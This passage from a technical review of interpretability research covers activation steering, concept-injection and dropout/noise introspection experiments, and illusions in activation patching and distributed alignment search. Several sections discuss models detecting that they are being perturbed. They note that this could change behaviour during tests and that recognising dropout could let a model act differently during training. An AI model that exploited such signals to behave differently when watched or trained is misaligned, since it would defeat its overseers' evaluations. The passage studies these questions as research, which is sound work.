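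Wurgaft and colleagues got better evidence by searching in the opposite direction, from outputs to activations. They chose a path along the output curve and used optimization to find activations that would produce each output on it. The search didn't reward staying near the activation curve, but the results resembled that curve more than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. So the activations that give natural in-between answers tend to lie near the ring rather than in its empty middle. The ring's order is also visible in the raw averages before anyone fits a curve.

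The weekdays therefore seem to have a real geometric structure in the model, which straight-line steering misrepresents. The straight path makes the probability leap from one day to a distant one, so a researcher who steered only this way might wrongly decide that the model stores weekdays as unconnected items. Steering strength is misleading for the same reason, since setting α = 0.5 doesn't move the model's answers halfway from Monday to Friday.

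The same contrast appeared in two less familiar settings. In one, the team assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words. The activations came to form a curved sheet, and moving along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted position in that direction but barely changed it in the other. The other setting was a small network that predicts video frames of a car climbing out of a valley. Steering in a straight line between two positions produced frames with a blurred or unclear car, which then jumped to its destination. The correlations for the car were 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 in a straight line. However, the team calculated the "output" positions from the activations, so the frames are stronger evidence than the correlations.

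In all of these tasks, the experimenters knew the order beforehand. Nobody knows the order for refusal or flattery, or whether one exists. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, partly removed the need to know the order by training a small network to map activations so that distances between them match differences in the model's outputs. Their method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but not their order or a label for each prompt. Its paths strayed less than those of the earlier methods for weekdays and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but more for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a curved approximation is useful, which is about as much as the evidence supports. They don't claim that a smooth manifold exists in the model, because their data are a few hundred facts, each phrased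 in about twenty ways.

### How often steering works

Weekdays are an unusually tidy concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength that scored best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

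They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
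| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained only to detect | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model worked best by a wide margin. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers tested, steering past a certain strength also made the concept less apparent.

Jørgensen and Hansen think the benchmark was unfair to SAEs because it relied on labels that a language model had written for each feature. They instead used the tags that people give their posts on the question site Stack Exchange, labelling a feature "baseball" if its activity predicted that tag. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but less well than prompting. However, they discarded features that scored poorly on a measure of steering ability and kept only the best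 50 matches. Their result therefore shows that some SAE features steer well but, like the bridge example, leaves open whether a typical one does.

According to *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), by Gao, Peng and colleagues, Daniel Tan and colleagues had shown by 2024 that a steering vector's effect varies from input to input, can depend on spurious cues, and is brittle on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues cite Tan's paper and *Steering off Course* (2025), by Patrick Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, as evidence that straight-line steering often makes text less fluent and less varied and has unstable side effects.

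It is hard to predict which steering vectors will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) studied 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were in activation space and how well the resulting vector steered the model.

A model may have a suitable direction even when steering fails. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, Xu and colleagues' difference-of-means vector raised Gemma's accuracy from 50% to only 53%. Vectors they trained for the task and added at the same layer reached 97% to 99%. The difference of means had missed a direction in the model, or at least one that could produce the right answers.

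### Random directions and rival vectors

A steering experiment needs a comparison with other vectors of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards explaining things by analogy. The analogy vector raised the overall score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length did not change it.

Random directions aren't always so harmless. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards or away from story events labelled "social". At the highest strength, a random direction lowered the rate of these events by 7.8 percentage points. Compared with no steering, steering towards them raised the rate by about 26 points and steering away lowered it by about 33. Compared with the random direction, the changes were +33.9 and −24.9 points. The intended direction clearly mattered, but without the random control, steering away would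 have looked more powerful than steering towards. The study used only one random direction, and another might have raised the rate.

Random vectors are also a weak comparison, as the dispute over SAE errors showed. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. If a direction really represents Paris, adding it should make Paris words more likely relative to Tokyo words, adding the Tokyo direction should do the reverse, and adding random directions should do neither. The Tokyo test is the most useful, because a vector that only makes talk of capital cities more likely would fail it.

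A direction that passes may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour can never determine a unique steering vector. Suppose the later layers depend only on the first of two coordinates. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have identical effects, though they point in very different directions. For small pushes, the later layers act roughly like a matrix J, so two steering vectors have the same effect on the output if J maps their difference to zero.

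The argument is sound for a single prompt, but J differs between prompts. An addition with no visible effect on one prompt may have one on another, so a large enough set of prompts could narrow the choice considerably.

Their experiments covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v changed the measured trait by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also compared each difference-of-means vector with one from principal component analysis. The two vectors' cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet their effects differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

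These experiments compare steered models with each other but not with the unsteered model, so two vectors that both do nothing would easily pass. The result at −0.54 makes this a concern. Those two vectors point in partly opposite directions, and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so it should be about equally likely to raise or lower sentiment. It seems more likely that neither vector had much effect on sentiment than that both raised it equally. Even without these experiments, it remains mathematically true that a vector that steers well contains some part that matters, possibly mixed with a great deal that doesn't.

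### When the direction follows the letter

That mixture can mislead even when the steering effect is large. Gao and colleagues used NormBank, a collection of behaviours that people have labelled taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They presented the labels as options A, B and C, built difference-of-means directions from one label to another, and steered four models. As intended, steering raised the target answer's score relative to the other answer's, by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale after they subtracted the effect of random directions.

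Then they kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. If a direction represented "expected", it should now have pushed the models towards A. Instead, the directions kept pushing them towards the original letters. The score for the original letters rose by 3.00, and the score for the original meanings fell by 0.33. The effect on the letters was larger than the effect on the meanings under all five reassignments. It also carried over to new symbols. A direction built towards C pushed towards Z when the options were X, Y and Z, and towards 3 when they were numbers, whatever order the options appeared in.

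Gao and colleagues isolated the component of each vector that most directly affects the choice between option letters. This component made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect.

On Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgments about everyday actions, the direction followed the meaning rather than the letter. But Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers there and at later layers on NormBank, where they found that the letter effect emerged mainly in late layers. The difference in results may be due to layer depth as much as to subject. Either way, a researcher who had tested only the original lettering would have reported a direction for social norms.

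### What successful steering shows about representation

When steering works and the controls hold up, it shows what the network can be made to do. The later layers must respond systematically to the added direction, because the vector itself contains no instructions. The model already had the mechanisms for writing about bridges or explaining by analogy, and adding the direction activated them.

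To say that the network represents the concept along v, a researcher also needs to know that natural activations move along v when the concept is present. A difference of means meets this condition on its own examples by construction. But the AxBench table shows that detection and steering are only loosely connected. The direction trained only to detect concepts recognised them almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. Choosing SAE features for better detection raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A direction can carry information that later layers ignore, and steering can also succeed through a hidden pathway.

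If a concept normally moves the activation by 2 units along v, but steering needs a push of 40 units to have an effect, the response at 40 is weak evidence of how the model responds at 2. An effect that appears with pushes in the natural range is much stronger evidence that the model uses the direction in ordinary operation.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, steering almost surely produces an internal state that no prompt can reproduce exactly. There are only countably many prompts, so they can't cover a continuous space, and even a tiny push will usually lead to a state that no prompt produces. The proof rules out only exact matches, so a steered state might still be so close to a natural one that the later layers treat the two alike. Even so, if steering makes a model comply with a harmful request, there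 may be no wording of the request that would do the same.

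## Whether models can tell that they have been perturbed

If a model can detect that it has been steered or had noise added, its behaviour may change partly in response to being perturbed. Researchers usually treat the change in behaviour as a direct effect of the change in activations. Noise might, for example, change a test score by signalling that a test is under way. Some researchers have also proposed steering models so that they don't act on signs of being tested, which would work less well if the steering were itself such a sign.

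### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) steered models and asked whether they noticed, a method called concept injection. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its neural network and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the direction for one word, such as "bread", from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

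At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Neither reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected, which makes a false-positive rate above 3% unlikely.

Success depended heavily on where and how strongly Lindsey injected the concept. In Opus 4.1 it peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 2 to 4. Weaker injections usually led the model to report no injected thought. Stronger ones made the concept dominate its response. For example, injecting "dust" made the model describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and the model detected only 9 of 100 random vectors at that length.

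### Likelier words and likelier yeses

The main objection is that steering towards bread makes "bread" and related words more likely whether or not the model has detected anything. Saying the right word is therefore poor evidence of detection on its own, as it was for the model that called itself the Golden Gate Bridge.

Lindsey required the model to report a thought before naming it, because a direction for bread has no obvious link to the answer "yes". The injection might still lead the model to answer yes if that let it go on to mention bread, so Lindsey also tried a prompt that asked it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could mention bread either way under this prompt, and it still detected 18% of injections.

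An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey found no such increase on unrelated questions whose answer was no. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that a general shift towards "yes" explains the whole effect in small open models, though it says this may not apply to larger ones.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran stricter controls on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They kept the story about injected thoughts but asked questions whose correct answer was no even when a thought had been injected. At many layers, the model reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. At one of the better settings, it answered yes in 29% of coherent replies when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts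 into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injection, so some detection remains, but a good part of the raw detection rate at such settings may be a bias toward answering yes.

Another test is to reverse the injected vector. If injections worked only by moving the activation along a single "yes" direction, a vector that triggered detection should not do so when reversed. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) took differences between pairs of concept vectors and injected each difference in both directions into Gemma3-27B. For pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, both versions triggered detection 23.3% of the time, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

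Asking a question without a yes or no answer avoids the problem. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) listed ten words in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the label of the affected word or "none". They read the answer from the logits before the model had written anything, so it could not get clues from its own text. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters averaged 44% to 66% across several kinds of label.

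The team kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, which favours high scores. False alarm rates also varied widely. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B named a position on 87% of the trials without an injection. Injecting random directions of the same length gave below-chance accuracy, partly because an answer of "none" counted as an error.

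### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the objection about likelier words applies to how models name the concept, but not to how they detect the injection. In their main experiment, they injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

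Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were the same word, which is good evidence that it falls back on a default. This is weaker evidence that the injected concept never influences a guess. The program that graded the replies had instructions to be very lenient, so it may have counted near misses as correct, leaving mostly unrelated words among the errors.

Other results more directly separate detecting a disturbance from naming the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the reply began, the detection rate barely changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. We would expect this if the model detects a disturbance early and steering gradually pushes the right word into the reply.

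Detection still depends on the direction of the perturbation. Macar and colleagues predicted 44% of the variation in detection rates between concepts from the concept vectors alone. A model can therefore be more sensitive to some perturbations than to others, even if it can't name any of them.

### How the prompt changes the answer

Steering that stops before the question is asked can't directly affect the answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that its attention heads can read them later. The team removed the steering but kept these stored results, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

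With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a passage on how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Most of the increase with an injection therefore wasn't due to a greater general tendency to say "yes".

In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same passage raised false positives to 97% and cut accuracy from 75% to 38%. The original model reached its best accuracy, 84%, when it was given a block of meaningless Latin filler and then asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. The vague question is also easier to answer without detecting an intervention, because an injected concept may already be salient.

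Injections barely changed the model's answers to clear-cut factual questions. But they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions where the model was uncertain, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and by up to 39.1 points on the question about injection. Random noise of the same magnitude had almost no effect. Some of the shift may therefore come from an interaction between the concept and the model's uncertainty.

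The signal was much stronger inside the network than in its answers. The logit lens estimates what a model would output at an intermediate layer by applying the model's final output matrix to the residual stream there. With an injection, the estimated probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply before the output.

### A default "no" and the role of training

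Macar and colleagues found a possible cause of such denials in Gemma3-27B. Some features in its later MLPs, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active without an injection. An injection activates many earlier features, each sensitive to different directions, which together suppress the gates. When the team restored the gates' normal activations during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Zou and colleagues similarly found that one group of attention heads affects whether a model reports a change, while another affects where the model locates it.

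Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection in Gemma from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0 to 7.3%. Adding a single vector trained to produce correct reports raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, without adding false positives. Both results suggest that ordinary prompting understates what the model can report. The trained vector is weaker evidence about the model's untrained behaviour, because the training supplied the form of the right answers.

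When asked whether it detected an injection, the base version of Gemma, which had not been trained as a chatbot, answered yes about as often without an injection as with one. Macar and colleagues also tested Olmo-3.1-32B at each published stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, did not produce reliable detection. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But DPO may have made Olmo able to answer the question properly rather than made it sensitive to perturbations.

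### Dropout and noise

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of likelier words by using perturbations with no meaning. Their study, from the non-profit LawZero, covers eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They perturbed the output of every attention and MLP layer at each token of a chosen sentence. Dropout sets each number in the output to zero with probability p and divides the remaining numbers by 1 − p. At p = 0.5, each number has an even chance of becoming zero or doubling, so its average stays the same. Gaussian noise also leaves the average unchanged, so neither method pushes towards a concept.

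In a test of localization, each model received two copies of a sentence, one of them perturbed, and had to identify the perturbed copy. All eight models reached about 80% accuracy or more when the perturbation was strong enough, and most reached 100%. Most still reached 90% when the sentence was only three tokens long.

A model might choose the perturbed sentence regardless of the question. To check for this, the team showed each model two sentences on different topics, perturbed one, and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The perturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. Every model had a range of perturbation strengths at which it located perturbations better than chance and still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly.

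| Model | Highest dropout rate with no effect on localization | Highest rate with at least 95% on easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.012 | 0.52 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36 | 0.86 |

This rules out a strong bias towards the perturbed sentence but not a weak one. Suppose the perturbation adds 2 to the logit of the perturbed sentence's letter. If the model's knowledge of animals puts the right answer ahead by 5, the model still answers correctly. If it has no other basis for choosing, as might be true when someone asks which sentence was perturbed, the added 2 decides every trial. A stricter control would use a question about the two sentences that the model could only guess at, such as which one the researcher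 typed first.

Models might also identify the perturbed sentence because the perturbation makes it look like unlikely text. To test this, Fornasiere and colleagues compared the probability that each model assigned to the second copy with and without a perturbation. In most models the perturbed copy was more likely, so choosing the less likely text can't explain their success. The team suggests that the models may instead track how far the activations are from the manifold, but has not tested this.

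In the next experiment, models were shown a single sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. When it had not, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise, although Llama, Olmo and Gemma did worse. Unlike the localization experiment, this one included control questions, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. The answers to these mostly reflected each model's existing preference for yes or no, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the main result.

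Olmo's training history helps to explain the earlier finding about DPO. The base model located perturbed sentences almost perfectly, but was at chance when asked whether a single sentence had been perturbed. Checkpoints from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, stayed near chance at localization until late in that stage, well after they could answer the easy questions. DPO then made the model answer "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, but did not reduce its sensitivity. So for dropout and noise, localization appears in pretraining, while yes-or-no reports depend on later training. This is less certain for concept injections, because nobody has run this localization test with them on Olmo's base model.

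Two models could also partly name the perturbation. At the highest strengths, Qwen3-32B answered "noise" for 14.5% of sentences with noise but for no more than 1% of sentences with dropout. When the options were "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of control labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced the same pattern in either model. The ability to recognise dropout matters for safety because some developers use dropout only in training, so a model that recognises it could behave differently when it is being trained. According to their documentation, the tested models had not been trained with dropout or noise.

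### From a readable trace to introspection

Perturbations almost certainly change a model's activations in detectable ways. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that even a simple classifier should be able to tell dropout from noise using those activations. The classifier's success would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

The evidence also supports the claim that models can report a perturbation. In the localization experiments, the text gives no clue to the answer, so above-chance accuracy must depend on the altered activations. The main reservation is that a weak bias towards the affected position could look like a report. Yes-or-no reports are less reliable and vary with the model, the prompt and the kind of perturbation.

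Lindsey defines a stronger sense of introspection with four conditions. A model's report of an internal state must be accurate, depend causally on that state, and not be something the model could infer from its own output. The report must also come from a representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", and not merely from an urge to say "love". Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for this last condition.

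Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that accurate reports can't settle whether a model can tell it has been perturbed. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length could be highly accurate without representing anything about its own states. They also tested whether models distinguish an injection from an odd prompt. In some trials, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected injections with few false alarms, often classified these prompts as injections. Even when the options included a manipulated prompt, the models could not reliably tell the two apart.

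Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective, provided the report depends on an internal change and does not simply translate that change into words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) also uses a weaker definition, which gives less weight to privileged access. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "introspection" means. Under a weaker definition, some models introspect some of the time, but no experiment has yet shown that they monitor their own states in the stronger sense.

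The dropout and noise study also leaves open whether models detect the perturbation itself or just something unusual, because it compares perturbed sentences with normal ones, not with odd text. A useful next test would give a model a perturbed sentence and a misspelled one and ask it which had altered activations. The two Qwen models could name the perturbation, which suggests that they detect more than general strangeness, but a learned association between a kind of disturbance and a word could also explain this.

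In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model treated an injected concept as its own earlier intention rather than as interference. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the direction for "bread" at an earlier point, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it.

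In most steering experiments, researchers never tell the model that anyone might interfere with it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting concepts raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Models therefore probably rarely notice ordinary steering explicitly. A perturbation could still affect behaviour without the model reporting it, since the logit lens showed a strong signal in layers just before the one that produced the denial.

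## Right answers from pathways the model does not normally use

Patching or steering a model may produce the predicted answer only because it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand.

### A decision flipped by a silent unit

Their network passes an activation of four numbers, h, to three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

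unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

It then adds up the three outputs. A total above zero means class A, and a total of zero means class B. Each class has two natural examples. The mean of the A examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the mean of the B examples is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a B example should turn it into an A.

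| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, example 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, example 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, example 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 1, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, example 2, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

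Adding the difference makes the network classify both B examples as A, so a researcher who recorded only the decisions would count two successes. But for B's example 1, the whole total comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural examples. For B's example 2, the three units take exactly the values they have for A's example 1, so the rest of the network does what it does for a real A.

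Grant and colleagues point out that the flip through unit 3 disappears if the researcher first moves the patched activation to the nearest point between the two A examples. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural activation caused the flip. The test is less specific than they suggest, because the flip through unit 1 would disappear too. For both patched activations, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A examples. The total there is 0, so the network classifies it as B.

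### Harmless departures and delayed effects

Many unnatural activations are harmless. If the next layer depends only on h₁ + h₂, adding (3, −3) to (h₁, h₂) may take the activation far from anything natural, but the layer's result stays the same. Such changes make up the layer's null space. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to all the computation after the intervention, and call a change behaviourally null if it leaves the output unchanged for every activation in a chosen set.

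A sound experiment may even require a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a number b, and b is about 1 when another number, a, is low and about 5 when a is high. Swapping b between a low-a input and a high-a input creates unnatural pairs of values, but the output stays the same, which correctly shows that the size of b doesn't affect it. The swap could still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer, because it might change that layer's values before a later layer removes the effect.

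A harmful change can also look harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend their network to three classes and add a number c that depends on the context. The score for A is unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is unit 3 + c − 1. Ties between A and B go to A. When the difference is added to B's example 1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network then outputs A when c is 0, as the researcher predicted, but C when c is 1. Natural examples produce C only when c is above 1.25, so the intervention has made the network output C at a lower c, which a test in the usual context would not reveal. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change.

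### Learning which part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of an activation to change, whereas a difference of means is determined by the data alone. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows. For example, a network deciding whether two pairs of items are alike might check whether the items in each pair match, then compare the two results. DAS looks for a part of the activation that plays the role of one of these intermediate results.

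DAS rotates the activation into new coordinates, replaces some of them with their values from a run on another input, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the outputs match what the algorithm would produce if that intermediate result had changed.

The rotation matters because a variable may not line up with any single unit. In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a network should answer yes only when both inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get h₁ and h₂, and answers yes if their sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ held the first input, copying its value of 0.60 from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should change the answer to yes, but the sum is only 1.54. Rotating h₁ and h₂ back by 20 degrees recovers the original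 inputs, and swapping the first one then gives the expected answer every time.

Researchers score an alignment by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on the task with pairs of items. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

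### A loss that keeps swaps close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues found that three methods moved activations unnaturally far: Boundless DAS on Alpaca, and difference-of-means patching and SAE reconstruction in Llama 3 8B. They compared the altered activations with the natural ones that each method was meant to reproduce, using the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud.

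To reduce this distance, they add a second term to the training of DAS. Suppose a swap should produce an activation in which one variable is 3 and another is "red". The researcher averages natural activations from inputs with those values to get a target t, and penalises the swapped activation ĥ by

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

The penalty is smaller when ĥ is near the target and points in a similar direction. On Alpaca, adding a small amount of this penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

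They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the dimensions DAS swaps, using artificial activations from ten classes. Ordinary DAS had an accuracy of 99.7% and a distance of 0.032 along the two dimensions that mattered, while training on the new loss alone gave 99.9% and 0.007. In a harder test, they trained each alignment on some classes and tested it on others. Across 30 training runs, the distance on the training classes accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new ones. The shorter distance may not have caused the better accuracy, because the runs used different losses, which could have affected both.

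Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller departure from normal activations does not guarantee that there is no hidden pathway. Using an average as the target is another weakness. Their three-unit network classifies the average of the A examples as B, so pulling activations towards that average would make the intervention fail.

### The subspace illusion

Ordinary DAS training rewards the right output, regardless of how the network produces it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can produce a convincing direction in a part of the network that does not perform the task. The paper considers swaps along a single unit vector v. If the current input's activation h has component p along v, and the other input's activation has component p′, the patched activation is h + (p′ − p)v.

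In one example, a network turns an input x into three numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, which varies with the input, and h₂ would affect the output but is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would give the same output, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs determines the size of the change, which moves h₂ off zero. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would not change the output.

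Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 was a good place to look for an illusion because earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. Its output matrix maps a 3,072-dimensional activation space to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in that space have no effect on its output.

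The table shows the average percentage of the logit gap between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. At 100% the gap has closed, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name, which was the aim of the patch. The middle column leaves out the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation. For the residual stream, this is the part that doesn't affect where the name mover heads attend.

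| Where they patched | Learned direction | Without the ignored part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, but the one in the MLP does not. Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the output eliminates most of its effect, and replacing the entire MLP activation slightly helps the model give the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence about what the layer learned.

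They expect the problem to be common in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so its activations will usually vary with the message, including along directions that its output matrix ignores. The matrix can also write in nearly any direction, including the one the receiving component reads. DAS can combine an ignored direction that varies with the message and a direction that produces this output, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

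The result was similar for facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, DAS found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished without the ignored part. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a swap of this kind is closely related to ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by editing an MLP's weights. This could explain why such edits had worked in earlier studies even in layers that did not seem to store the fact.

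### A dispute about what counts as an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". Their main argument uses the network with three numbers. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the correct direction there, but part of that direction has no effect on the output too. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't change 2h₂ + h₃, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When Wu and colleagues patched from 5 into 1 using only the second part, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction had lost 80% of its effect, so it would fail the test.

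This figure depends on a detail of the calculation. Makelov and colleagues stretch the remaining part to length 1 before patching along it. Wu and colleagues write that stretching would make the loss larger, but the output works out to exactly 5, so the correct direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because only one line in this network affects the output and both directions reduce to it. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions here. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the three coordinates can make the illusory direction the natural one.

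Wu and colleagues' general point still holds. Natural activations vary along many directions, and we have no reason to expect later layers to use all of them. A real variable may therefore lie partly in the null space, so a direction isn't false just because removing that part weakens its effect.

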